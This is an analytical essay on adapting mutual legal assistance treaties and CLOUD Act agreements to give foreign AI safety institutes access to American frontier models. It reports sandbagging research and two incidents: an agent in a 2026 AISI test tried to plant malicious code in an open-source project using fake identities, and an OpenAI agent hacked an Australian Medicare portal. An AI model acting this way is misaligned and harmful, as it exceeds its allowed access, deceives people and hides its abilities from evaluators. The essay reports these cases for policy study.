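# Cross-border evidence agreements as models for giving foreign safety institutes access to frontier AI

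## What a foreign safety institute needs and what stands in its way

AI safety institutes are government bodies that evaluate advanced artificial intelligence. Britain opened one in November 2023, now named the AI Security Institute (AISI), and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Most of the models these institutes want to test come from a few American companies, so institutes outside the United States have to ask for access to models governed by American law. No treaty covers such requests, but treaties do cover a similar problem, the collection of evidence abroad for criminal cases. Lawyers have had decades to work out who may ask for what, who checks the request and what happens to the material afterwards. It is unclear how much of that experience would help a safety institute.

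Suppose an American company plans to release a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, in a month. AISI asks to test it now, because it wants to know whether the model can attack a computer network and whether its safeguards would stop it from helping a criminal do so. This would be an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which it learned in training. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. In this example, the United States is the developer's state and Britain is the evaluator's state.

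### What an institute can learn at each level of access

The value of the test depends on how much access to the model the company gives the institute. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels.

With black-box access, the institute sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. This is enough for the network attack test, in which the AI Security Institute (AISI) sets up a simulated network, gives the model some tools and watches how far it gets. AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these multi-step simulations from start to finish. The company can also supply a version that differs from the public product, either one that was never trained to refuse requests or one with the filters around it switched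 off. Charnock and colleagues count both as black-box access. But testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so a poor score may mean that the model lacks a skill or that nobody found the right way to ask.

Grey-box access adds some internal information or controls. The institute might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the institute's own data. Fine-tuning helps test for sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability during an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an AISI paper, one team fine-tuned five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those. Black-box methods failed because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model convincingly, so an institute that could only send queries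 might well have reported their low scores as accurate. Further training consistently brought out their full performance, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough. The same training sometimes raised the ordinary models' scores too, so a jump in score does not prove concealment.

White-box access lets the institute study and change a model's weights and internal workings. The institute can alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and see whether this reveals a capability that no prompt had produced. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such interventions exposed dangerous capabilities that input-output testing had missed.

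*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that audits should go further, which is compatible with treating black-box access as a minimum. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access after a large jump in capability, and white-box access for a step change or when the release decision depends on the result. A sliding scale like this would probably suit an agreement between states better than a fixed entitlement, because deeper access takes more of the company's resources and brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Even the probabilities of output words can be enough to work out a model's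 size and parts of its design.

### Four things that might cross the border

"Access" is a vague term to use in a treaty. It could mean giving the institute test results, a connection to a running model, the company's internal records, or the model's weights, and the risks of each differ considerably.

Test results carry the least security risk, since a score on a set of hacking tasks doesn't show anyone how to copy the model. A full report, however, may describe how the testers got past a safeguard, which attackers could use until the company fixes the weakness. AISI also shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. An American company may welcome sharing with AI companies but be less sure about the other recipients.

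A connection to a running model leaves the weights on the company's servers, and the company can cut the connection at any time. But someone who asks the model enough questions can partly copy it by training another model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London think tank RUSI, mentions the case and rates the risks of each type of access. The paper covers private evaluators and leaves out government regulators, but unauthorized people could get an institute's login details just as they could a private firm's.

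A running model can also cause damage itself. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents internet access during a cyber test and turned off the companies' filters to measure the most the models could do. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The people affected in July worked for neither the institute nor the developer. They could just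 as easily live in a third country, and an agreement that dealt only with leaks would not cover them.

Internal records include logs, reports of the company's own evaluations, transcripts of its attempts to break its safeguards, and descriptions of the training data. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues call access to these "outside-the-box" access. It lets an institute check a company's claims and aim its own tests better. But transcripts can contain hazardous detail, on specific pathogens for example, and training methods are among the information competitors would most like to have. The company can black out passages before it hands a document over, but afterwards it has no technical means of getting the contents back. Of the four, records are the most like what evidence treaties already transfer, because they are documents and data that exist before anyone asks for them.

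The weights are especially sensitive because anyone with a copy can use all of the model's capabilities and train away its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, a leak that no agreement could have undone. But an institute can get white-box access without a copy. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers can use many white-box methods through a controlled interface or on the company's premises. An agreement can therefore set the depth of access separately from the location of the weights. A negotiator who treats the two as one term will give up more than necessary or ask for more than the test requires.

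### The interests and the law that guards them

An agreement would have to protect sovereignty, secrets and security on both the British and American sides. Discussions of company risk tend to omit the British side.

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory and over the companies under its law. The American government has an interest in deciding which foreign officials examine American technology, and it acted on that interest in 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the government wanted its own review to come before AISI's tests of new American models. It then reversed its block on British testing, according to Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Britain wants to judge for itself the systems that its public and hospitals will use. According to the Oxford Martin School's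 *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026), a House of Commons committee warned in July that the country might not be able to rely even on allies for access.

The legal barrier is a lack of power over foreign companies. AISI cannot compel any company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as dependent on developers' goodwill. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told MPs in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that Britain keeps its access through "capability, not statute", and that none of the leading developers is incorporated or trains its models in Britain. Britain also has no general system for approving AI before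 release, as it has for medicines. When a member of another committee raised this, Narayan answered that regulators mostly check compliance after release, while AISI assesses models before it, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript that witnesses had not yet had the chance to correct.

The company's secrets include its training data, the design of its model and its training techniques. Trade secret law protects this information only as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that hands material to a foreign government without firm conditions could lose legal protection for it as well as control of it. Trade secret theft can also be a crime, and American prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets over information about Google's AI data centres.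 AISI keeps the details of its own methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, as it explained under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute. It therefore cannot simply send its test questions to the company and have the company send back the scores.

Security means keeping model weights and dangerous knowledge away from people who would misuse them. Export controls, one of two bodies of law that serve this purpose, require government permission before technology reaches a foreign country or a foreign national. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an American directive of June 2026 that required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on the company's own staff. Under an order of that kind, British testers could not get access by travelling to the United States.

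The other body of law is classification, which restricts information to people with a security clearance. RUSI notes that the US government uses a classified threshold to decide which models it asks to preview before release. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a UK government paper, argues for a public institute partly because some tests draw on weapons knowledge so sensitive that only governments can run them. Even two friendly governments might therefore withhold from each other part of the reason for a test, or for refusing one.

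### Why evidence agreements are a natural place to look

Prosecutors faced a similar problem long before safety institutes did. A detective in London who needs emails stored by an American company has no authority in the United States, and a blocking law may forbid the company to disclose them to a foreign government. Countries responded with evidence agreements. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), one government asks another to gather evidence for a criminal case, and a central authority in each country sends, receives and checks the requests. A CLOUD Act agreement, named after a 2018 American statute, lets each side's authorities send orders for data directly to companies in the other country. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime gives a larger group of countries common rules on electronic evidence.

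AISI's request is similar. A private company holds something that a foreign public body needs, the company's own government has reasons to be careful, and everybody wants to limit who sees the material.

The main difference is that evidence agreements serve criminal cases about past events. An investigator names an offence, usually points to a suspect or an account, and asks for records that already exist. AISI suspects nobody of a crime. It wants to know what a model might do once millions of people have it, and most of the information it needs will not exist until someone runs the test. Some standard safeguards therefore do not apply, such as dual criminality, the rule that the conduct under investigation must be a crime in both countries, and a judge's assessment of whether there is good reason to think an offence took place. Agreements between financial supervisors, who inspect banks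 routinely, may be a closer model on this point.

No published work appears to apply these treaties to model evaluations in any detail. Parallels between the two fields are therefore inferences from the texts, except where a named author has drawn them. To keep the comparison honest, it helps to put the same questions to every treaty, and to every real case in which a government sought access to a model:

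- Who may ask? It could be a prosecutor, a court, a ministry, or a technical body like AISI that has no investigative powers.
- Whom do they ask? A request can go to the company, or to the government of the developer's state, which then deals with the company.
- What may they ask for? The answer should name one or more of the four things above and, for a model, the level of access.
- Who checks the request? Under voluntary testing this may be nobody except the company's lawyers.
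- On what grounds can the other side refuse? A company that tests voluntarily needs no grounds at all.
- How may the institute use what it receives? A condition on this is a use limitation, and it would settle whether AISI may pass findings to intelligence agencies, to other institutes or to the public.
- How long does it take? The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, Charnock and colleagues report, yet outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In July 2026 the MP Charlie Maynard complained that AISI had only interim results on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a compressed testing window; Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate them. In the example of the model due out in a month, permission that arrives in week five is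 worth very little.

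## Mutual legal assistance treaties

Until the late 1970s, an American prosecutor who needed evidence from another country usually had to ask a court to send a foreign court a request for help, known as a letter rogatory. International law does not require the foreign court to answer it, as Palmer (2018) notes in *Mutual Legal Assistance*. A mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT) obliges the countries that join it to help each other. The first American MLAT, with Switzerland, took effect in 1977, and the United States signed one with Britain in January 1994.

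The British treaty is easy to study because both governments have published so much about it. The UK Government's *United States No. 1 (2009)* contains the full text with amendments that the two governments signed in 2004. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty with the United Kingdom on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (1996) includes the American negotiators' analysis of the original text, which restricted the recipient's use of evidence more than the amended text does.

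### From a London detective to an American company

Suppose the London detective who needs emails stored by an American company is investigating a fraud. The treaty gives her no right to approach the company or an American prosecutor. Her request goes first to the British central authority, which is the Home Secretary or an office that the Home Secretary designates. The request must name the authority running the case, describe the case and the facts behind the request, and specify what evidence she wants and why. The central authority has some discretion over the form, content, number and priority of the requests it sends, so it may not send a weak one. In an emergency, it can make the request orally and confirm it in writing within ten days.

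The American central authority is the Attorney General, who has delegated the work to the Justice Department's Criminal Division. Its lawyers check the request against the treaty and are supposed to tell London immediately if it falls short. They can meet some requests themselves, but to get the emails they have to ask a federal court for an order compelling the company to hand them over. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, notes that foreign police who want data stored in the United States have to meet the warrant requirements of the Fourth Amendment. A judge must therefore find good reason to believe that the emails contain evidence of a crime before British police can get them.

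The company therefore receives an order from a court in its own country, which it can obey without breaking American laws on disclosure to foreign governments. It can invoke American legal privileges, such as attorney-client privilege, but it cannot object that the British request breaks the treaty, because the treaty gives private parties no right to obstruct a request. An employee then certifies that the company made the records at or near the time of the events and keeps such records as a regular part of its business.

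The emails go to London. The Justice Department reports the outcome and must give reasons for anything it has refused. The American government pays for most of the work. Britain must return the documents as soon as practicable, unless the United States waives this requirement.

### How long it takes

The US Department of Justice counted a tenfold increase in foreign requests for computer records between 2000 and 2012. In December 2013, President Obama's review group on surveillance estimated that requests took about ten months on average, and some took much longer. CLOUD Act agreements have since given British and Australian police a faster route to some data by letting them send orders directly to providers, so the average wait for the remaining requests could be shorter or longer today.

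The procedure can move quickly when both sides want it to. The Senate committee's report describes a Texas fraud case in which the prosecutor needed bank records from Panama shortly before trial. Panama produced them promptly under its own MLAT with the United States, and the prosecutor called them "the crowning blow" to the defence. EFF blames the usual delays mostly on officials' unfamiliarity with the other country's data laws, and favours more resources and training over bypassing the treaties.

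If EFF is right about the cause, requests under an agreement on model testing might take less than ten months, since they would involve only a few companies and the same few officials each time. They would need to be much faster, because after a ten-month wait, a model that had been due out in a month would have been in public use for nine, and the company might well have replaced it.

### Refusal, dual criminality and limits on use

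Under Article 3, a central authority may refuse a request that in its government's opinion would impair "its sovereignty, security, or other essential interests" or go against important public policy. By the treaty's wording, only that government decides whether the danger to security is real. The central authority may also refuse if the offence is political or purely military, or if its own courts could not try the person because of an earlier acquittal or conviction.

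The limits on refusal are mostly procedural. Before a state refuses a request, it must consult the requesting state about whether it could help subject to conditions. The American negotiators gave the example of information that would be useful in both an ordinary criminal case and a political prosecution. The state holding the information could provide it for use only in the ordinary case, and a recipient that accepts such a condition must comply with it.

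The governments also exchanged notes in 1994 on what "important public policy" meant. They agreed that it included a state's objection to another state extending its jurisdiction too far beyond its borders. Britain had in mind re-export cases, in which American law still applies to American goods after they have left the United States, and warned that it might refuse to help with such cases. The roles could easily reverse over AI, where an American official might regard a British wish to examine American models before release as the same sort of overreach.

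Some treaties also let a country refuse a request if the conduct is not a crime in both countries, a rule known as dual criminality. Palmer stresses that it need not be the same offence in both. The rule is more common in extradition, where a person's liberty is at stake, than in requests for evidence. EFF wants it to be mandatory for evidence too, so that a democracy never has to help a foreign government prosecute blasphemy or criticism of public figures. The British and American negotiators considered and rejected a general rule, but they excluded competition cases, partly because Britain did not then treat anti-competitive conduct as a crime. The 2004 amendments also apply a narrow version to tracing bank accounts, where the duty to help covers money laundering and terrorist activity that both countries punish, plus any other crimes the two governments add.

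Article 7 limits how a state can use the evidence it receives. In the 1994 version, Britain could use American evidence only for the purpose it had stated, unless the Americans agreed otherwise. The amended version lets the recipient use the evidence in any of its criminal investigations, in closely related civil or administrative proceedings, and to prevent "an immediate and serious threat to its public security". Once the evidence has properly become public, the recipient may use it for anything. Any other use needs the sending state's consent. If the sending state has attached extra conditions, it can ask the recipient to explain how it used the evidence.

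If the requesting state asks, the other state must keep the request's existence secret. In the 1994 talks, the British delegation also worried that evidence it sent to Washington would be released under the American Freedom of Information Act. The two sides agreed that the limits on use would prevent this, but they left an exception for American prosecutors, who may have to show a defendant any evidence that helps the defence. Negotiators of a testing agreement would have to check each country's disclosure laws in the same way, because an institute's promise of secrecy would offer little protection if a court or legislature could override it.

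### A request for the logs of the Medicare breach

The 2026 breach of an Australian government website is about as close as a frontier model has come to a case involving an MLAT. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes how the agent failed to get non-public data from one health body and then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

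OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, and staff there found the message the next day. The company wrote that it had seen no evidence of access to patient records. It offered a briefing and "supporting evidence".

Suppose the Australian Federal Police had opened an investigation into unauthorized access to a government computer. Australia has its own MLAT with the United States, but what follows is inferred from the British one. According to the State Department's letter in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with the United Kingdom on Mutual Legal Assistance on Criminal Matters* (1995), many of the British treaty's provisions resemble those in other American treaties, although details may differ.

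The police would ask for the agent's logs from 19 June, the instructions its operators had given it, and the security team's records from August. All of these already exist, an American company holds them, and they concern a specific event on a known morning. The police could make the request before charging anyone, because the treaty covers any step in the investigation of an offence. Breaking into a computer is a crime in both countries, so a dual criminality rule, if there were one, would probably not stop the request.

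Naming a suspect would be difficult because computer crime laws generally require intent, OpenAI has said that the breach was unintentional, and a piece of software carried it out. An American judge might reasonably ask who had committed the crime. But investigators often start without knowing that, and they would need the logs to find out.

The published accounts mention no treaty request, warrant or court order. OpenAI offered its evidence voluntarily, then apologised and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* judged the company's engagement since then constructive, but the timing and method of its original disclosure inadequate. OpenAI will not face criminal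 penalties, according to a Guardian story cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. The answer would determine whether the treaty could be used, because police cannot make a request under it without a suspected offence.

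The Australian government has agreed to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. If Australia adopts it, police could investigate the company's own omissions without having to prove what anyone intended the agent to do. But American law may have no equivalent offence, and the United States could then refuse Australia's request for evidence under a treaty that requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries.

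### A request to test the next model

The Australian AI Safety Institute might also want to test OpenAI's next agent before release, with no police involved, to see whether it too would break into a government website. The result would arguably be more useful than what the police want to know, but the treaty gives the institute no way to request access.

The first obstacle is that a request must state the nature of the proceedings, and safety testing involves none. The amended British treaty lets regulators request help when they investigate conduct with a view to prosecuting it or referring it to prosecutors, but it expressly excludes matters in which the regulator expects neither prosecution nor referral. A safety institute that tests a model before release normally expects neither. This provision comes from an agreement between the United States and the European Union, so the Australian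 treaty may have no equivalent.

If Canberra sent the request anyway, the Justice Department could reject it as outside the treaty without considering essential interests. The treaty's list of assistance ends with any other help that the central authorities agree on, but that help must still serve a criminal case. The courts would not help either. The American negotiators noted that case law does not permit assistance for foreign investigations that law enforcement authorities are not pursuing, and a judge would also have no offence to consider.

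Even if a judge wanted to help, the treaty provides for testimony, documents, searches and the seizure of objects, and a test result is none of these until someone runs the test. Palmer makes the same point about production orders under the Budapest Convention, saying that they cover stored data but not data that does not yet exist. An American court can order a company to hand over a file, but the treaty does not describe an order to keep a model running for three weeks, with its filters off, while foreign officials experiment on it.

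An agreement that simply copied the MLAT's list of assistance would cover a model's weights more easily than it would cover a supervised connection to the running model, even though the weights are the most dangerous thing an institute could receive. The weights are a stored file, so in a criminal case the police could at least ask for them, on the theory that they are evidence in the way a weapon is. The American government would almost certainly refuse on security grounds.

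The last obstacle would be the treaty's restrictions on use. An Australian institute would presumably want to share its findings as widely as AISI does, but Article 7 would require American consent for nearly all of that sharing. The exception for threats to public security covers only immediate and serious ones, and it would be hard to apply to a model that is a month from release and might help criminals after that.

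### Parts that a testing agreement could reuse

The review by the developer's state is worth keeping, but the American institute, CAISI, would be a more natural central authority than the Justice Department. The department's lawyers can tell whether a request describes a crime, but they are not the right people to judge whether three weeks of fine-tuning access would expose a company's training methods.

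Refusal on the ground of essential interests needs more caution. A government can claim that foreign access to almost any frontier model affects its security, so copying the clause word for word would let the United States refuse every request. The duties that accompany the clause are more valuable. When the White House blocked British testing in 2026 and then reversed the decision, no treaty required it to consult Britain first, consider conditions or explain itself. Terms like those of Article 3 would have required it to consult, and terms like those of Article 5 would have required it to give reasons. Britain might still have been refused, but it would have known why and could have offered something in return.

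Two provisions in Article 5 come close to describing a joint evaluation. The state that carries out a request must follow the method the other state specifies, so far as its own law and practice allow, and must help people named in the request take part in carrying it out. The American negotiators explained the rule on method partly by citing forensic tests, whose accuracy can depend on following the right procedure. By analogy, American staff could run a test designed by AISI in the United States, with AISI staff present. However, AISI would have to show the American staff its questions, which it prefers to keep confidential.

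Companies would like such an arrangement less. A Justice Department official once told Congress that MLATs were a means of "overcoming bank and business secrecy laws", and the treaty reflects that aim. It gives no rights to a company whose secrets are at stake. The American government can choose whether to impose conditions to protect third parties' interests in an item that it seizes and transfers. Companies may tolerate that when a court wants a few emails, but a developer that gives an institute deep access to an unreleased model would want protections that it could enforce itself.

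The Senate committee's report quotes one commentator's view that many foreign governments negotiated these treaties mainly to stop American prosecutors from collecting evidence abroad on their own authority, for example with subpoenas. Article 18 of the British treaty addresses this concern by requiring each side to consult the other before enforcing an order against someone in the other's territory in a matter the treaty covers. If the talks fail, the side seeking enforcement can go ahead 21 days after giving written notice, provided that at least 60 days have passed since the request for consultations.

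AISI cannot compel anyone, so it has no comparable power to give up. Australia may soon have such a power, because its planned AI regulator would be able to penalize companies that refuse to let the Australian institute independently check their models. The United States might then want an agreement for its own reasons, at least to ensure that Australia consults it before fining an American company.

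## The CLOUD Act agreements with Britain and Australia

Since October 2022, an agreement made possible by the CLOUD Act has let British police and intelligence agencies bypass the MLAT for much of the data that American companies hold. The Act grew out of a dispute over a search warrant unrelated to Britain.

In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant requiring Microsoft to hand over a customer's emails. Microsoft, which stored the emails on servers in Ireland, refused. A federal appeals court ruled that such a warrant could not compel the company to produce data stored only outside the United States, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. According to *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, a 2024 paper by Matt Perault and Richard Salgado for CSIS, a Washington think tank, the Justice Department was keen to avoid a defeat there and saw a chance to have Congress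 settle the matter first.

Foreign governments had also spent years pressing the Justice Department and the FBI for a practical way to get messages from American companies, and some of those pressing hardest were close allies. Congress dealt with both problems in the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, which President Trump signed on 23 March 2018 as part of a spending bill. The Act made the case before the Supreme Court moot.

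### A duty to produce data and a power to make agreements

The Act responded to the Microsoft case by requiring providers under American jurisdiction to preserve or disclose data in their possession, custody or control, even if they keep it abroad. EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026) explains that a provider may ask a court to modify or quash certain orders when disclosure could violate the law of a qualifying foreign government. The judge weighs both governments' interests, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence and whether there is a less damaging way to get it.

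Salgado (2025), in *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado*, told a House subcommittee that a US blocking law had presumptively barred American providers from disclosing the content of messages to foreign governments or intercepting messages for them, and that a violation could be a felony. The bar applied even when the user, the crime and the victim were all in Britain. The CLOUD Act addressed this by authorizing executive agreements with foreign governments, under section 2523 of title 18 of the US Code. Salgado, who spent 13 years running law enforcement and security matters at Google, describes an executive agreement as a conditional lifting of the blocking law, one country at a time.

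Most foreign anger at the CLOUD Act concerns the duty to produce data. The power to make agreements is more relevant to a safety institute, because it shows how a state can let its companies deal directly with a foreign authority without giving up all control.

### From a London detective to an American company, again

The detective in London who needs a fraud suspect's emails can now get an order under British law, which an office of the British government certifies as complying with the agreement. The order goes to the American company, which sends the emails to London. No American judge reviews the order, and the Justice Department may never learn of it.

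The agreement removes the American prohibition but doesn't itself oblige the company to answer. Any duty to comply comes from British law. Parliament passed an act in February 2019 that lets British courts order companies abroad to produce stored data, and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 provides for interception. Without the agreement, a company that received such an order might have to break either British or American law. Under Article 2, the agreement's purpose is to resolve such conflicts (Galbraith 2020, *Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law*).

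If the company declines, the detective can either ask the British authorities to enforce the order or go back to the MLAT, which the agreement leaves in place. Salgado expects some refusals, so he wants to keep the MLAT as a fallback. An order under the agreement should still usually be much faster than an MLAT request. When the United States and Australia signed their agreement in December 2021, the US Department of Justice said it would significantly reduce the time investigators take to get data.

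### How a country qualifies

The Attorney General must determine, with the Secretary of State's agreement, that the partner country meets the Act's standards. These include respect for human rights, due process and the rule of law. Membership of the Budapest Convention counts in a country's favour. The partner must also lift its own blocking laws for American orders. The agreement itself must not require providers to be able to decrypt data, a condition that became important in Britain's dispute with Apple.

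The Attorney General then certifies the determination to Congress, which has 180 days to block the agreement. To block it, both houses must pass a joint resolution and either get the president's signature or override a veto. Since the president's administration will have negotiated the agreement, opponents would normally need two thirds of each house. That makes congressional review a weak check on any single agreement, although it forces the administration to explain its decision. The US Department of Justice (2020) sent the Senate the British agreement, its side letters, the Attorney General's certification and an explanation of how Britain met each requirement.

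The United States and Britain signed their agreement on 3 October 2019. According to the IELR Blog (2020), Attorney General William Barr made his determination that November and Congress had the complete certification by 10 January 2020, so the agreement could have taken effect on 8 July 2020. It took effect on 3 October 2022, three years after the signing. The Australian agreement took more than two years just to negotiate, from October 2019 to December 2021. Both countries are close American allies with similar legal systems, and the CSIS paper calls the agreements "relatively easy deals to strike".

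An agreement expires after five years unless the Attorney General renews the determination and reports to Congress on how the agreement has worked. Either side can also end the British agreement on a month's notice. The Justice Department renewed it in late 2024, five years after Barr's determination but only two years after the first orders became possible.

### Limits on orders and on the use of data

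An order under the British agreement must concern a serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. Its purpose may be to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute such a crime.

Britain may not intentionally target American citizens, permanent residents or anyone on American territory. The United States may not target people on British territory, but it may target British citizens elsewhere. Galbraith traces the difference to European Union law, which still bound Britain during the negotiations and barred it from treating its own citizens better than those of other member states. When British agencies watch someone who writes to Americans, they will inevitably pick up some Americans' messages, and the agreement requires them to minimize how much of this material they acquire, keep and pass on.

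A court, judge or other independent authority in the requesting state must be able to review the order, either before enforcement or during enforcement proceedings. This reverses the MLAT procedure, in which an American judge decides whether British police have presented enough evidence. Under the CLOUD Act, the United States examines the British legal system once every five years and otherwise relies on it.

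A provider that reasonably believes an order falls outside the agreement can object to the authority that issued it. If they can't settle the matter, the provider can turn to its own government, which then discusses it with the other government. The Act also requires the United States to reserve the right to declare an agreement inapplicable to any order that does not properly fall under it. The American government can therefore block such orders, but only if it learns of them.

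Britain opposes the death penalty, so American prosecutors must get British permission before they use data from a British provider as evidence in a death penalty case. British prosecutors need American permission to use data from an American provider when a case raises free speech concerns for the United States. Each government kept control over the use it could least accept and allowed data sharing in all other cases.

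The agreement also bars each side from requesting data on another government's behalf, and requires each to get the other's approval before passing data to a third country. The Justice Department has complained that Britain is slow to approve such transfers, partly because the two sides disagree about how much the Americans must reveal when they ask. AISI could face the same dispute if it wanted to share test results with the Australian institute, because it would have to show American officials enough of the results for them to decide.

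### Twenty thousand orders one way and 63 the other

The Justice Department's November 2024 report to Congress gave the first figures on the use of the British agreement. Salgado reviewed them in Lawfare, a website on law and national security. By October 2024, Britain had sent 20,142 requests to American providers, an average of about 27 a day since the agreement took effect, while the United States had sent 63 to British providers.

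Britain issued 20,105 of its requests under the Investigatory Powers Act, mostly to intercept communications. Only 37 were orders for stored data of the kind the London detective would use. MLATs cannot be used for wiretaps, so the agreement mostly gave Britain access it had not had before. It took almost no work off the Justice Department, whose burden Congress had hoped to relieve, and Britain went on sending MLAT requests at the same rate as before.

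According to British figures in the report to Congress, the agreement contributed to 368 arrests in the first half of 2024, the seizure of 94 firearms and the identification of 41 threats to life. Salgado points out that the report omits how many of the 20,142 requests produced anything useful and how many Americans' messages the British collected in the process. This makes it hard to judge whether Britain needed so many orders.

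The United States had little reason to send many requests, because most British providers are telephone companies with customers inside Britain, whom the agreement bars it from targeting. Some of the providers that did receive American requests were reluctant to answer them because they feared liability under British data protection law, even though both governments had agreed that disclosure was lawful. The Justice Department complained that the British government had done little to tell providers that they were allowed to comply.

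In June 2025, Salgado judged from companies' transparency reports that Australia had made far fewer requests than Britain and that its agreement did not yet seem fully operational.

### Unfinished talks and foreign objections

The United States has also negotiated with Canada and the European Union. The EU authorized its negotiators in June 2019, and the US Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* includes joint statements from September 2019 and March 2023 on the EU talks. Neither negotiation had produced an agreement by June 2025, when Salgado urged Congress to see both completed.

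Privacy groups opposed the agreements from the start. In October 2019, a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked Congress to block the British agreement. The coalition objected that an order needs only a "reasonable justification based on articulable and credible facts", which it considered vague and probably weaker in some situations than the American standard of probable cause. It also objected that the agreement does not clearly require a judge to approve an order before the company hands over the data.

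The law professors Jennifer Daskal and Peter Swire defended the agreement as an advance for privacy that accounts for how often evidence of a purely local crime is stored in another country. The CSIS paper adds that governments frustrated by the old system had tried harsher methods, including passing laws to keep data within their borders and arresting companies' employees. These are good reasons to have an agreement, but they don't really answer the coalition's complaint about the standard, since a faster procedure could have had a stricter test.

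Supporters also criticise the agreements. Salgado regrets that the American government no longer sees foreign investigations as it did under MLATs. He proposes that a foreign authority notify the Justice Department whenever it sends an order to an American company, possibly with a short period for objections. He takes the idea from the EU's rules on electronic evidence, which in some situations give the provider's home country ten days to review another member state's order. The CSIS paper also favours sending copies of orders to the Justice Department, but warns that approving every request in advance would bring back the delays of MLATs.

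Foreign governments mostly object to the duty to produce data, since it may let an American court obtain a European ministry's files if an American company stores them. France's SecNumCloud certification requires legal and technical safeguards against such demands. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would give public authorities ways to reduce their dependence on foreign cloud providers.

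On 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable telling them to push back. International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026), which relies on Reuters for the cable's contents, reports that they have until 19 December to raise the matter with foreign officials. Rubio's concern is commercial as well as legal. He warned that rules and public tenders could shut American companies out of growing markets, and cited debates in Malaysia as a sign that resistance had spread beyond Europe.

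*US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (The News International, 2026), which also draws on Reuters, reports that the cable gives diplomats three arguments. The first is that American law has safeguards, including Justice Department oversight and judicial review. The second is that many other countries have similar rules on data held abroad. The third is that the Act differs from Chinese law, which the cable describes as compelling companies to hand over data without due process or a right of appeal.

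The comparison with other countries is fair, and Britain's surveillance law is a good example. The argument from judicial review is weaker than it looks, because the CLOUD Act's special procedure for conflicts with foreign law applies only to governments that have an agreement with the United States. A conflict with French law would not qualify unless France or the EU had one. A provider could still ask the court to respect French law on general principles, but the result would be less certain.

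### Britain's secret order to Apple

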